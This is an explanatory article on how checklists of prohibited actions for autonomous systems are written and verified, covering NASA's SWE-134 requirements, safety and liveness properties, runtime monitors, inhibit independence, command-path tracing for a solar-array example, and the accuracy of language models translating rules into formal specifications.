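# Checklists of Prohibited Actions in Autonomous Systems: How They Are Verified and What They Can Establish

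## What a checklist of prohibited actions contains

A checklist of prohibited actions lists what an autonomous system must never do and records how engineers confirmed that the software prevents each action. Engineers write these checklists for spacecraft, factory robots, driverless taxis and, more recently, AI agents. They identify each dangerous action, work out how the software could perform it, and add a safeguard to prevent it. A reviewer then confirms that each safeguard exists and works.

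An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out at least some of its actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a robot vacuum cleaner and a spacecraft that fires its thrusters while out of radio contact. Because no person checks these actions first, any safeguard against a dangerous one has to be in the system before it starts work.

### Basic terms

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. An unguarded saw blade spinning in an empty room is a hazard because it could cut someone who walked in. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) uses a slightly broader definition that also includes conditions outside the system.

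A prohibition is a requirement that the system not perform a given action, either at all or under stated conditions. A path is a sequence of program steps, commands or events that could lead the system to perform that action. A block is anything that stops a path before the action occurs. One common kind of block is an inhibit, a physical or logical barrier that must be removed before a hazardous function can operate, such as the safety catch on a drill. Most prohibited actions can be reached by more than one path, and a block on one path does not stop the others.

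Each line of the checklist is an item, which names either one prohibition or one protective feature that a reviewer has to confirm. A tick records the reviewer's judgement, based on stated evidence, that the item is satisfied. A person makes this judgement even when a tool produced all the evidence.

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements were the right ones. NASA, borrowing from the engineering society IEEE, says verification shows that "you built it right" and validation shows that "you built the right thing". Ticking items on a checklist is verification, so a reviewer can tick every item correctly even if the list omits the most dangerous thing the machine does.

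### The parts of a usable item

Take a robot arm that lifts boxes off a conveyor inside a fenced cell with one gate. Its builders worry about the arm hitting somebody, and the first line they write is "robot cannot harm people". A usable item for the same arm looks more like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forbidden action | The arm's motors draw power |
| Conditions | The gate has been open for more than half a second, in any operating mode, maintenance included. A missing signal from the gate switch counts as "open" |
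| Block | The controller reads the gate switch before every motion command. Separately, a relay on the gate itself cuts motor power |
| Evidence | Code review of all six routines that can issue a motion command; log of 40 gate openings, ten in each of four modes; the same test with the switch cable unplugged |
| Software version | Controller release 2.3.1 |
| Signature | Name of a reviewer who did not write the code, and the date |

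The first version names an outcome. Whether the arm harms anyone depends on where people stand and how heavy the box is, and no routine in the program performs an action called "harm" that a reviewer could search for. Given that line, the reviewer can tick it on faith or refuse to tick it, and there is no test that would settle the matter. The second version names something a meter can register. If the motors still draw power one second after the gate opens, the item has failed, and everyone can see that it has. (The half second is there because no relay acts instantly. Without it the item would fail every test.)

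Items this precise cover fewer dangerous actions. The arm could throw a box over the fence with the gate shut, and the gate item would still pass. "Robot cannot harm people" covered that case, but was worded in a way nobody could check. The usual remedy is to write a separate item for each dangerous action and to keep reviewing the hazards for actions missing from the list.

Evidence is the part that varies most in quality. NASA's *SWE-134*, a handbook page for the software safety requirement of that number, defines objective evidence as an unbiased, documented fact showing that assurance staff confirmed or performed an activity. Test records can meet that definition, as can meeting minutes with an attendance list or a dated email stating that somebody did the confirmation. The log of 40 gate openings is much stronger evidence than such an email, because it shows what happened when the gate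 opened and not just that someone looked. *SWE-134* also calls for test results item by item.

The version belongs in the item because the code that implements the block can change. A tick for release 2.3.1 is not evidence about release 2.4 until someone shows that the change did not affect the block. NVIDIA's *Software Unit Verification Checklists*, published for safety-related vehicle software, includes a question about whether each completed copy is clearly tied to the software interfaces it covers. Reviewers also need the exact commands that the developers ran and their output.

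NVIDIA requires every fragment of the software to have at least one reviewer who did not write it. Each reviewer must fill in and sign their own copy of the checklist.

### Reminders, reviewers' prompts and compliance records

Checklists do different jobs in different fields. Flight crews read them before take-off, and surgical teams before the first incision, as reminders not to skip steps they already know how to do. For someone reviewing another person's software, the hard part is noticing a fault at all. The success of checklists in cockpits is therefore weak evidence about their use in software review, which researchers have studied in separate experiments.

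Two other kinds of checklist are relevant to whether software blocks a prohibited action. One lists prompts for people reading code, and the other records whether the software has the required features.

Prompts for code readers go back at least to IBM in the 1970s. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal procedure in which a team of about four people checks a design or program for errors. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, runs the session, and the designer, the coder and a tester take the other roles. The team gets an overview, and each member studies the material individually. They then meet for at most two hours at a time while one member paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch. Whoever produced the work then fixes the errors, and the moderator checks the fixes. If the fixes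 touch more than five percent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

The checklists came into use because, as Fagan put it, people "have to be taught or prompted to find errors effectively". His sample questions are small and concrete, such as whether the code tests the correct condition (X being on rather than off) and whether each branch target is correct. He suggested building the list from a trial inspection, by classifying the errors it uncovered by type and cause and noting the clues that revealed them. This method is sensible for catching mistakes that programmers keep making but poor for building a list of prohibitions, because the action that matters most may be one that no earlier program has performed.

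Fagan reported results from a COBOL program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna. Inspections caught 82 percent of all the errors found by the end of the program's first six months of use. In systems programming, inspections caught about two thirds of the errors reported during development. These figures measure the whole procedure, including the trained moderator and individual preparation, so they do not show how much the checklist contributed. They also include errors of every kind, most of which probably had nothing to do with safety.

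The practice spread and became routine. IBM's manual *Inspections in Application Development* (1978) had separate code checklists for COBOL, PL/I, FORTRAN and Assembler. *New peer review checklist for embedded* (2018), a checklist for C code in devices, divides its questions among three reviewers, who look at five to ten lines at a time after automatic tools have found the easy faults. NASA's software engineering directive (2022) requires project managers to use a checklist or a formal reading technique in every planned peer review.

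A compliance record, by contrast, lists required features, and a completed copy records that each one is present and the evidence for it. In NVIDIA's version, the reviewer answers a series of questions about a software interface and may enter PASS at the end only if every earlier answer was yes. NASA's *PAT-082*, a checklist for certifying the software of crewed missions, calls for evidence in 12 domains and for stakeholders' acceptance of the remaining risk. This makes it similar to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

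The two kinds overlap in practice. Fagan's summary form had a space for the moderator's signature. He also insisted on fixed exit criteria for each stage of a project because he thought a checkpoint without them was "too negotiable to be useful". NASA's catalogue of templates includes both a checklist for inspecting C code and a matrix for recording compliance with the whole software directive.

### NASA's requirement SWE-134

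NASA publishes one list of required safety features in full, as requirement SWE-134 in section 3.7.3 of a directive that took effect on March 8, 2022 and expires five years later. The requirement applies to the manager of any project with safety-critical or mission-critical software in NASA's classes A to D, which range from crewed spacecraft to basic research software. Software counts as safety-critical if it contributes to, controls or mitigates a hazard, so code that blocks a hazardous action is itself safety-critical. A manager can get relief from a requirement only if designated technical authorities approve and the risk and reasons are recorded.

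The twelve items, in plain words:

| Item | What the requirement demands |
|---|---|
| a | The software starts and restarts in a known safe state |
| b | It moves safely between all its predefined states |
| c | When it terminates a function, it ends in a known safe state |
| d | An operator needs at least two independent actions to override it |
| e | It rejects out-of-sequence commands where the wrong order can cause a hazard |
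| f | It detects accidental changes to memory and recovers to a safe state |
| g | It checks the integrity of its inputs and outputs |
| h | It checks prerequisites before executing a safety-critical command |
| i | No single software event or action can initiate an identified hazard |
| j | It responds to abnormal conditions in time to prevent the hazardous event |
| k | It handles errors |
| l | It can put the system into a safe state |

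NASA defines a safe state as one in which hazards are inhibited and every hazardous actuator is in a non-hazardous condition. A system may have several safe states.

Only four of the twelve items are prohibitions. Items e and i forbid something outright, item d forbids an override by a single action, and item h forbids a command until certain conditions hold. The other eight require a capability. No item refers to specific equipment, such as a thruster or a hatch, so each project has to supply its own dangerous actions from its hazard analysis, the study in which engineers identify what could cause harm and how to control it. If a project ticked "rejects out-of-sequence commands" without listing the commands and which sequences are dangerous, the item would be little better than "robot cannot harm people".

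**Item e** deals with commands that are harmless in one order and dangerous in another. Suppose the brakes on the robot arm hold it up whenever the motors are off. Powering the motors and then releasing the brakes is normal operation, but releasing the brakes first drops the arm. To satisfy item e, the software has to track which commands it has executed and reject any new command whose required predecessor is missing. Commands can arrive in the wrong order by accident. NASA's *8.22*, a handbook page on hazardous commands, lists channel noise, link outages, equipment malfunctions and human error as causes of wrong commands, and warns that longer command paths make them more likely. It also counts a command as hazardous if all it does is remove an inhibit or otherwise weaken the control of a hazard, so "release the brakes" would qualify even if the arm didn't move.

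As evidence, NASA expects requirements and design documents that describe the sequence control, and tests in which the software rejects commands sent in the wrong order. A reviewer would look for, for example, a log entry showing that the software rejected command A because command B had not yet run.

**Item h** is broader. Before the software executes any safety-critical command, it has to check that the conditions for doing so safely hold. NASA's examples include the correct mode and configuration, parameters within range, the availability of the components involved, and the proper sequence. If a condition fails, the software should reject the command and alert the crew, the ground operators or the controlling program. Item h overlaps with item e on sequence, but it also covers the state of the machine at the moment of the command. For example, "release the brakes" can come in the right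 order and still be wrong because a motor has failed in the meantime.

An earlier edition of NASA's *SWE-134* page shows that item h has two competing aims, since a safety-critical command must work when the system needs it but not when the system is in the wrong mode or state. NASA calls a function a must-work function if its failure to act is hazardous, and a must-not-work function if its unintended action is hazardous. Each prerequisite that engineers add makes an unintended action less likely but a failure to act more likely. Reviewers who looked only for prerequisite checks would pass an emergency stop that first waits for confirmation from a failed sensor.

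Under **item i**, no single event may be enough to cause a hazard. If a sensor reading is corrupted, a command is mistaken or a routine runs when it should not, at least one other thing must also go wrong before the hazard arises. NASA's stated reason is to guard against single points of failure. A handful of successful tests cannot establish compliance, because the item covers every event the software could produce. NASA therefore asks for analysis as well as tests, such as a failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. Finding the paths to a hazard is laborious even for a single function, as NASA's worked analysis of a solar array illustrates.

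Much of what item i requires depends on the words "single" and "identified". If the same routine in the robot's controller both read the gate switch and operated the relay, a single bug in it would defeat both blocks, and the arm would fail item i even though the diagram shows two blocks. This is why the relay in the example sits on the gate itself. NASA's software safety analysis includes checking that the software does not undermine the independence of the inhibits. The word "identified" means that item i covers only the hazards recorded in the project's hazard analysis.

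NASA supplies reviewers with a worksheet for the twelve items, PAT-035, which its *New PAT in SWE-134* describes as an expanded checklist covering each one in detail. Projects may modify it and use it as often as they need. They will need it more than once, because NASA's assurance staff have to assess the source code against items a to l at every code inspection, test review, safety review and project milestone.

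## Stating exactly what must never happen

Under NASA's twelve items, each project has to name its own dangerous actions, and the wording determines what a reviewer can check. NASA's handbook page *Software Safety Analysis* gives the example of a spacecraft that launches with its solar array folded under a fairing, the shell that protects the spacecraft during ascent. An array that unfolds inside the fairing could wreck the spacecraft, so the project needs a rule like "never deploy the array before the fairing separates".

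### Safety properties and liveness properties

Computer scientists call a rule that something must never happen a safety property. Lamport (1977) used the term this way in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* and contrasted it with a liveness property, a statement that something must happen. The term has little to do with injury, so "the program never prints the letter q" is also a safety property.

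Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea exact. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property as a set of runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. In symbols, with σ for a run, σ_i for its first i states and β for any continuation:

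$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Suppose a log shows the array deploying at second 140 and the fairing separating at second 200. The first 140 seconds already break the rule, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo that.

The requirement "the array always deploys eventually" is different because no finite log can show a violation, so no test of it can fail. Even if the array is still folded ten years after separation, it could deploy in the next second. This makes the requirement a liveness property, which Alpern and Schneider define as one where every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property.

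Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "Deploy the array, but not before separation", deploying the array is the liveness part and not doing so before separation is the safety part. Engineers can replace the liveness part with a deadline, such as "deploy within 60 seconds of separation". A deadline is a safety property because a finite record can show that it was violated, such as one in which the array is still folded 61 seconds after separation.

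### What a monitor can enforce

Safety properties also suit a checklist because of how software can be blocked from breaking a rule. One simple way is to use a monitor that observes each step the software is about to take and halts the software if the step would break a rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

His argument rests on the monitor having only the steps of one run so far. It has no information about other runs the program might have produced, so the rule must be one that each run passes or fails on its own. It also has no information about later steps, which may never come, so it must halt the program if the steps so far are unacceptable, even if later steps would have put things right. Any halt comes after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is, by definition, a safety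 property.

In Schneider's example, a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it halts the program if the program tries to send a message.

Some requirements, such as not leaking a secret, fall outside this class. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on how its output would change if the secret were different, and a single run doesn't contain that information. To prevent leaks with a monitor, designers have to enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, which also blocks harmless messages.

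Not even every safety property is enforceable. Schneider considers a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can halt the program but can't halt the clock, so the violation arrives anyway. The 60-second deadline for the solar array has the same trouble. (If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, halting the program does prevent the violation.)

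The result applies to monitors that can only halt a program. A monitor that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Schneider also assumes that the program can't tamper with the monitor or take steps the monitor doesn't observe, which designers of reference monitors also require. Halting a machine can cause physical harm, which halting a desktop computer rarely does. For example, if a flight computer halts halfway through a parachute sequence, the capsule crashes even though the computer has obeyed every prohibition.

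### One prohibition written three ways

In NASA's example the software detects separation from three break wires, and it concludes that the fairing has gone when two of the three indicate it. Here is the prohibition in English, in temporal logic (a notation for the order of events) and as a simplified check in code:

```
English:  The software must never deploy the solar array
          before the fairing separates.

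Logic:    (not deploy) W separated

Code:     if command == "solar_array_deploy" and broken_wires < 2:
              reject(command)
```

The English sentence is vague about "deploy", which could mean that the motors get power or that the array starts to move. Read literally, it also forbids a legitimate prelaunch test in which staff power the motor controllers to check the array end to end, with restraint pins in place and people kept out of the area. Everyone on the project understands that the sentence is not about that test, but the wording makes no exception for it.

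The W in the formula stands for "weak until", which means that deployment cannot happen before separation, and cannot happen at all if separation never does. The ordinary "until", usually written U, would also require separation to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider give the ordinary "until" as an example of a property that is neither safety nor liveness. The formula treats "deploy" and "separated" only as symbols, so somebody still has to define which hardware events they refer to. It also permits deployment at the instant of separation, whereas NASA's sequence waits 30 seconds.

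The code specifies exactly what the computer will do, but it replaces "separated" with "at least two wires read as broken" and "deploy" with the name of one command. It also omits the reason for the rule, so a programmer who later adds a second way to deploy the array gets no warning from this line.

Rules for AI agents lose meaning in the same way. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for a shop's customer-service agent in both words and formal checks. One rule is that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The check accepts a payment method if it matches the one on record or if its identifier contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't test whether the gift card exists, so the identifier of a nonexistent card would pass, though other parts of the shop's software may well catch it. Kamath and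 colleagues call the translation faithful, and the omission is easy to miss on a quick reading.

Formalising a rule can also add a useful requirement that the written version left out. Another of the shop's rules requires the agent to confirm the user's identity before any task. The formal check for looking up an order also requires that the order belong to that user.

### Command, effect and state

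The code above forbids a command, but blocking that command would not keep the array folded. In NASA's example, the inhibits are two electronic switches on the power feed to the deployment motor controllers. The deployment sequence closes both switches, and so does slr_dply_mc_pwr_test, a command used for the checkout at the launch site. A check that rejected the deployment sequence and the individual switch commands by name would still let the test command power the motors.

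NASA deals with this by keeping the test command out of every sequence stored on board and the ground software's command database. Later in the same example, engineers add two more hazardous commands to the analysis, so a list of forbidden names that was complete at the design review would have been out of date before the flight readiness review.

A prohibition can name an effect instead of a command, such as "the motor controllers never receive power before separation". This covers every command, including ones that nobody has written yet, and engineers can check it with a meter. But someone then has to find every way the software can cause the effect. Schneider makes this point about his message rule, which holds only if the definition of "send" includes every way to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

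A prohibition can also name a state, such as "the array is never out of its folded position while the fairing is attached". This wording also covers a latch that breaks and releases the array without power. It is closest to what the engineers care about, but no software check can stop a latch from breaking, so a reviewer who ticks the item also needs evidence about the mechanics. A project will probably want all of these wordings, with the state in the hazard analysis, the effect in the checklist item, and the commands in the list of things to block.

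### Conditions the software has to infer

Most prohibitions apply only when certain facts hold. These facts make up the trigger condition, and recognising them can be harder for the software than obeying the rule. A robotaxi that must not pass a stopped school bus first has to identify the bus and its signals. For the solar array, the software has to determine whether the fairing is still attached using only the readings from three wires.

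How the software combines those readings determines which mistakes it makes. Suppose each wire gives a wrong reading one time in a hundred, in either direction, and the wires fail independently:

| Rule for concluding "separated" | Wrongly concludes separation | Misses a real separation |
|---|---|---|
| Any one wire reads broken | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

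Requiring only one of the three wires makes the array much more likely to deploy early, and requiring all three makes it much more likely never to deploy. NASA's rule of thumb for reviewers is that trigger logic with several ORs is a risk where an unintended action is hazardous, and logic with several ANDs is a risk where a failure to act is hazardous.

The calculation assumes that the wires fail independently, but in NASA's example two of the three share an analog-to-digital converter, which a single electrical fault can disable. The hazard report had listed three independent sensors, so the project must change either the design or the report. If the converter failed once in a thousand times and made both wires read as broken, the two-of-three rule would wrongly indicate separation about 0.13 percent of the time instead of 0.03 percent, but the result of the code check would not change.

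### Functions that must work and must not work

The simplest way to satisfy the rule "never deploy before separation" is to remove the function that deploys the solar array, but the spacecraft would then get no power from the array. NASA classifies solar array deployment as both a must-work and a must-not-work function, and notes that this is not uncommon.

Sometimes the two demands conflict. In another of NASA's examples, a crew cabin has software that stops all oxygen flow when two of three smoke detectors indicate fire for five consecutive cycles. Oxygen supply is a must-work function, and a false alarm would disable it. NASA accepts this risk because a fire does harm sooner than a lack of oxygen does. The crew has about an hour and a half before the lack of oxygen could injure or kill anyone, which is long enough to put on suits and restart the flow by hand.

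More often, engineers define a window in which the function is available. For the parachutes in NASA's analysis, the software accepts the arm command, which powers the firing circuits, in only three mission modes. It accepts the fire command only within five seconds of the arm command. Such a function needs at least two checklist items, one that prohibits it outside the window and one that requires it to be available inside the window. Schneider's halting monitor could enforce only the prohibition.

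### Denylists and allowlists

A denylist D names the forbidden actions, so the software may perform any action x ∉ D. With an allowlist A, it may perform only the listed actions, x ∈ A. Both give safety properties, because a single forbidden action is a violation that nothing later repairs.

If engineers knew every action the system could take, they could convert a denylist into an allowlist, or the reverse, by taking the complement, and they would pick whichever was shorter. The choice matters when some actions have not been listed, because a denylist permits those actions and an allowlist blocks them. The two hazardous commands added late to NASA's example would have passed a denylist written at the design review, but an allowlist from the same date would have rejected them.

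A denylist requires a search for every dangerous action, repeated after each change to the software. An omission goes unnoticed until the system performs the action. An allowlist blocks every action not on it, including harmless or necessary ones. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the looser one as well, but may rule out runs that the looser rule allows. The strictest possible rule permits no runs at all.

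NASA's parachute analysis uses an allowlist of modes. The software accepts the command for the firing power in prelaunch checkout, ascent and landing, and rejects it in every other mode. If a later release added a mode for an emergency landing and nobody updated the list, the parachutes would not fire in that mode. A test of the new mode would probably expose the omission, since people tend to notice when a function is blocked. This is an advantage over a denylist, but only if someone tests the mode before it is needed.

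An allowlist also doesn't remove the gap between commands and effects, because it permits an approved command even when that command closes two switches instead of one.

### Translating rules with language models

Few people who understand a hazard can also write temporal logic, so a language model could help by translating their rules, if it does so accurately. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what AI agents may do. It reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations from plain language into a formal planning language were semantically correct, meaning that they described the intended problem. It also warns that a verifier may pass an unsafe plan if the specification is wrong.

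The figures come from Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*. The planning language is PDDL, in which a problem file lists objects, a starting state and a goal for a planning program to reach. The tasks are toy problems about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Zuo and colleagues gave each model an English description of a task and compared the problem file it wrote with a reference file. Their algorithm turns both files into graphs, fills in facts that the goal implies, and looks for a one-to-one matching of objects, so differences in naming don't count as errors.

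The 24.8 percent figure is for GPT-4o, working without examples. A parser could read 96.1 percent of its files and a planner could solve 94.4 percent, so most of the wrong files passed both tools. The 34.2 percent figure is for Gemma 2 27B, an open model, after fine-tuning. Many errors came from the models declaring types for objects in domains that have none, and scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake. Part of the gap therefore comes from breaking a convention of the language rather than misreading the task. None of the tasks was to translate a prohibition.

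The scores are also out of date. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a sample of 300 problems, and it scored 79.7 percent. The highest possible score was 80.7 percent, because in 58 of the problems the English text didn't match the reference. They found the same defect in half of the floor-tile problems, 3,086 of 6,172. That is about a fifth of the whole test set, too little to explain a score of 24.8 percent.

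On harder problems, models still produce files that run but are wrong. In the same experiments, Sonnet 4.6 solved only 40.4 percent of Text2Zinc, a set of constraint problems, on the first attempt. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, found that generated problems often passed a parser, a planner and a critic model but didn't match the reference, especially when they involved time or quantities. This was also true of newer models, including GPT-5.5.

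Asking the model to check its own translation is not a reliable fix. In the experiments of Vaccarino and colleagues, self-review broke 11.8 percent of the specifications that had been correct, more than it repaired. Fixed, rule-based checks with a test before accepting each rewrite broke 1.3 percent. But these checks share a weakness that is serious for prohibitions. If the translation leaves out a constraint, the file permits more but can still run without errors, so there is no failure to diagnose.

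Schneider advises deriving the consequences of any formal rule, or running it on particular scenarios, and comparing the results with what people meant. For the solar array, an engineer could try the formula on the launch-site checkout. If "deploy" means supplying power to the motor controllers, the formula rejects the test, and the team has to write down an exception that people had understood but never recorded.

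## Finding and blocking every path to a prohibited action

Once a team has worded a prohibition, it has to find every path by which the software could break it. NASA's guidance on software safety analysis describes a procedure that works backwards from the equipment. Engineers identify the dangerous function and the inhibits that prevent it. They list every command that removes one of those inhibits, and then everything that could issue such a command. They then examine and test the block on each path, and repeat the analysis when the software changes.

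### Naming the function and its inhibits

The engineers start from the project's hazard reports. If a report lists "flight software inadvertently deploys the solar array" as a cause, they add solar array deployment to the list as a must-not-work function. Deciding how broadly to define such a function takes some judgement. NASA's example is a spacecraft that could lose control of its attitude, the direction in which it points. "Maintain attitude control" includes navigation, thrusters and tank pressure, each with its own sensors, commands and fault responses, so the analysis would be very hard to organise. "Operate the pressure relief valve" is so narrow that the team would need several more entries covering the same sensors and valves. NASA chooses "maintain tank pressure". Its rule of thumb is to define the function as broadly as possible without bringing in many more sensors and actuators.

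The rigour NASA asks for depends on what else controls the hazard. It asks for less where two mechanical controls also guard against the hazard, and more where software controls several of the inhibits on it. The solar array needs more rigour because software can close both of its inhibits, the transistor switches on the power feed.

*Independence of Inhibits* (Schaeffer and Schmidt, 2012) quotes NASA's rules, which require three inhibits for an operation that could kill someone and two for one that could injure people or destroy the system or the mission. Two switches are therefore enough to protect the mission. The restraint pins and exclusion zones give further protection during ground tests, when people work near the array.

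The rules for payloads on expendable rockets are stricter about what counts as an inhibit. It must be electrical or mechanical hardware, and an operator's control counts only as a control of an inhibit. Code that rejects a command is a useful block, but it doesn't count towards the two or three inhibits required. The inhibits must also be independent, so that removing one never removes another, and so must the controls that operate them. Two separate switches easily qualify as independent inhibits, but it is harder to make their controls independent when one computer commands both.

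### Tracing commands back to their initiators

Three commands close the switches in NASA's example. Two of them, slr_dply_mc_low_close and slr_dply_mc_hi_close, close one switch each, and slr_dply_mc_pwr_test closes both. The engineers then look for initiators, meaning anything that can issue one of these commands. NASA tells them to search onboard automatic sequences, fault responses, sequences that put the vehicle into a safe mode, ground scripts, operators' console scripts and test scripts. They must also include changes of vehicle state or mode, because these can start a stored sequence.

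Fault responses are easy to overlook because their purpose is protective. NASA describes one that closes an isolation valve when tank pressure drops. Closing the valve may cause a pressure spike upstream, which triggers a separate response to high pressure. In another example, a watchdog timer restarts the flight computers if they miss five consecutive check-ins. The timer also runs while the computers are starting up, so it could restart them repeatedly, with no way for ground controllers to intervene. The team fixes this by disabling the watchdog during start-up.

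NASA recommends enabling a fault response only while the fault it handles is possible. An emergency parachute response has no use during ascent, and switching it off then removes a path that engineers would otherwise have to block. NASA's *Software Safety-Critical Requirements* reproduces related advice prompted by Mars Observer, a probe that fell silent in 1993 as it approached Mars. Designers should make sure that fault protection acts properly in every spacecraft state and that a fault response doesn't interrupt a critical activity unless it can ensure that the activity finishes.

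For the solar array, the search finds two initiators:

| Initiator | What starts it | What it does | What guards against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar_array_deploy, an automatic sequence | Flight software, 30 seconds after two of the three break wires indicate that the fairing has separated | Closes both switches | Two wires must give a wrong reading. The power unit also rejects the commands unless the vehicle is in the "Solar Array Deploy Prep" state, and counts each rejection |
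| SA_E2E_checkout, a test script | The test conductor, by hand, at the launch site | Closes both switches with slr_dply_mc_pwr_test | No onboard sequence contains the command, and neither does the ground command database. Pins and exclusion zones protect staff |

The table has no row for an operator who sends the two switch commands by hand. NASA's parachute analysis counts manual commands, and a reviewer would want them included here too, although the power unit's state check would block those commands for most of the flight.

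A reviewer should also ask how the vehicle enters the Deploy Prep state, which NASA's example leaves out. If it enters that state when the break wires indicate separation, the state check gives no protection against a false separation signal, because the same wrong readings would both start the sequence and put the vehicle in the state that allows it. If the change of state depends on something else, such as a ground command, the check is a separate barrier.

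### The shared converter

Two of the three break wires share an analog-to-digital converter, so the vote among them is weaker than it appears in the table. NASA's entry for the automatic sequence describes all three as independent, and the engineers find the shared converter only later in the analysis, when they trace the wiring.

Each signal goes from its wire through a converter and then a network switch to the rocket's two flight computers, and from there across a triplicated connection to the spacecraft's two flight computers. Wires 1a and 1b connect to different sides of converter 1, but the converter has no internal protection against a ground fault, an unintended connection to electrical ground. Wires 1b and 2a share network switch 2, which NASA accepts because the switch is fully redundant inside. A diagram would show both shared parts, but the engineers needed to know how each was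 built to tell which mattered. NASA advises software analysts to bring in avionics specialists for this work.

A converter fault that made both wires read "broken" would start the sequence with the fairing still attached, unless the state check stopped it. A fault that made both read "intact" would leave only one working wire, which can't produce the two votes needed to deploy the array.

NASA's engineers find the shared converter while analysing deployment as a must-work function, where the concern is a missed deployment. But the finding also undermines the entry for the must-not-work function. A reviewer who ticked that entry because it described the wires as independent would have to withdraw the tick. If the project corrects the hazard report but not the design, the record is accurate but the array remains exposed to a single converter fault.

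### One sequence that removes two inhibits

A stored sequence can undo the independence of inhibits without any hardware fault, simply by sending several commands in a row. Schaeffer and Schmidt illustrate this with a tank whose relief line has three valves in series, each with its own command. If the tank pressure rises above 100, a trigger starts a stored sequence. They give five rules for checking such a system:

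1. No sequence may remove more than one inhibit on the same hazard.
2. No sequence may do so by calling another sequence.
3. No trigger may start several sequences that together do so.
4. No trigger may do so by starting a sequence in response to another trigger or sequence.
5. No single telemetry reading may do so by setting off several triggers.

The rules come down to one condition. Let I_h be the set of inhibits on hazard h, and let R(e) be all the inhibits that an event e ends up removing, once engineers have followed every call and trigger. Then for every event and every hazard:

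$$|R(e) \cap I_h| \le 1$$

Solar_array_deploy fails this condition because it closes both switches. NASA's current guidance allows that. NASA says that limiting every sequence to one inhibit is often impractical, and that stored sequences also improve safety because operators send fewer commands, so they make fewer mistakes, and can recover from trouble faster. But NASA expects projects to protect such sequences with prerequisite checks, interlocks and independent triggers.

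This is a reasonable trade, but it changes what the two switches protect against. If one transistor fails and conducts when it should not, the other still keeps the motors off. The pair protects no better than a single switch against a false separation signal, because one sequence closes both. Protection against a false signal comes from the vote among the wires and the state check in the power unit.

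NASA's *Additional Requirements Considerations for Use with Safety-Critical Software* further asks that the software check a functionally independent parameter before issuing any sequence that could remove an inhibit, and that it use a separate control path, with different functionality, for each inhibit on a hazard. The vehicle state would qualify as an independent parameter if it didn't come from the break wires. The requirement for separate control paths looks harder to meet, since both closing commands come from the same sequence and go to the same power unit.

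### The command that closes both switches

The test command appears to violate item i of SWE-134, which bars any single event from initiating a hazard, because one message closes both switches. NASA concludes that the command poses little risk during the mission because it is kept out of the onboard sequences and the ground command database.

That argument has some merit, because a command does nothing until something sends it. If no sequence issues the test command and operators have no entry to select for it, sending it prematurely would require an earlier mistake.

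The flight software still recognises the test command, though. NASA's parachute analysis shows that operators can send commands that aren't in the database. The parachutes' arm and fire commands are also left out of it, and operators can send them by typing the raw command into a protected window. A later update could add the test command to a sequence by mistake. Corruption could also turn a harmless command into the test command if their codes differed by one bit. NASA's additional requirements therefore call for command codes that a single bit flip can't make dangerous.

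Leaving a command out of the database may even remove a safeguard. When an operator selects a command that the database marks as hazardous, the console shows a confirmation prompt. The prompt highlights Cancel by default and puts the OK button in a different place from the original send button, so an accidental double click sends nothing. A command with no database entry can't be marked as hazardous there. NASA's final list shows the parachutes' arm and fire commands as hazardous but without the two-step protection.

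Whether the test command complies with item i depends mainly on the power unit. If the unit's state check covers the test command, it would reject a stray copy during ascent. The hazard would then require both a stray command and a wrong vehicle state, which satisfies item i. If the launch-site test bypasses the state check, one received message is enough to power the motors. Keeping the command out of the database would make that message less likely, but it wouldn't change the number of events required, which is the criterion in item i.

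NASA's example doesn't show which of these is true. An engineer could find out by sending the command to a simulator set to ascent and watching whether the rejection counter goes up. If it doesn't, the team could make the software accept the command only before launch, or split it into two commands. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space programmes, similarly requires that spacecraft software take two independent and unique command messages to switch off a fault-tolerant capability that guards against a critical or catastrophic hazard.

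### How each kind of block can fail

NASA describes three common blocks on hazardous commands: prerequisite logic, interlocks and sets of commands that must arrive together.

Prerequisite logic checks the software's state or mode, as item h of SWE-134 requires. For example, the command that detonates a payload's separation bolts should do nothing while the vehicle is in a prelaunch mode. The software checks its own record of the mode, so this block fails if that record is wrong. A vehicle that wrongly entered its landing mode during ascent would accept landing commands.

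An interlock checks a physical condition before the software executes a command. NASA's example is a wind tunnel whose turbine can't start unless the access door is closed and locked. The interlock can be defeated by a stuck door sensor or by a technician who tapes the sensor down to get through a day of tests. A check that runs only when the start command arrives also gives no protection if someone opens the door a minute later. The robot arm's controller avoids most of that problem because it reads the gate switch before every motion command.

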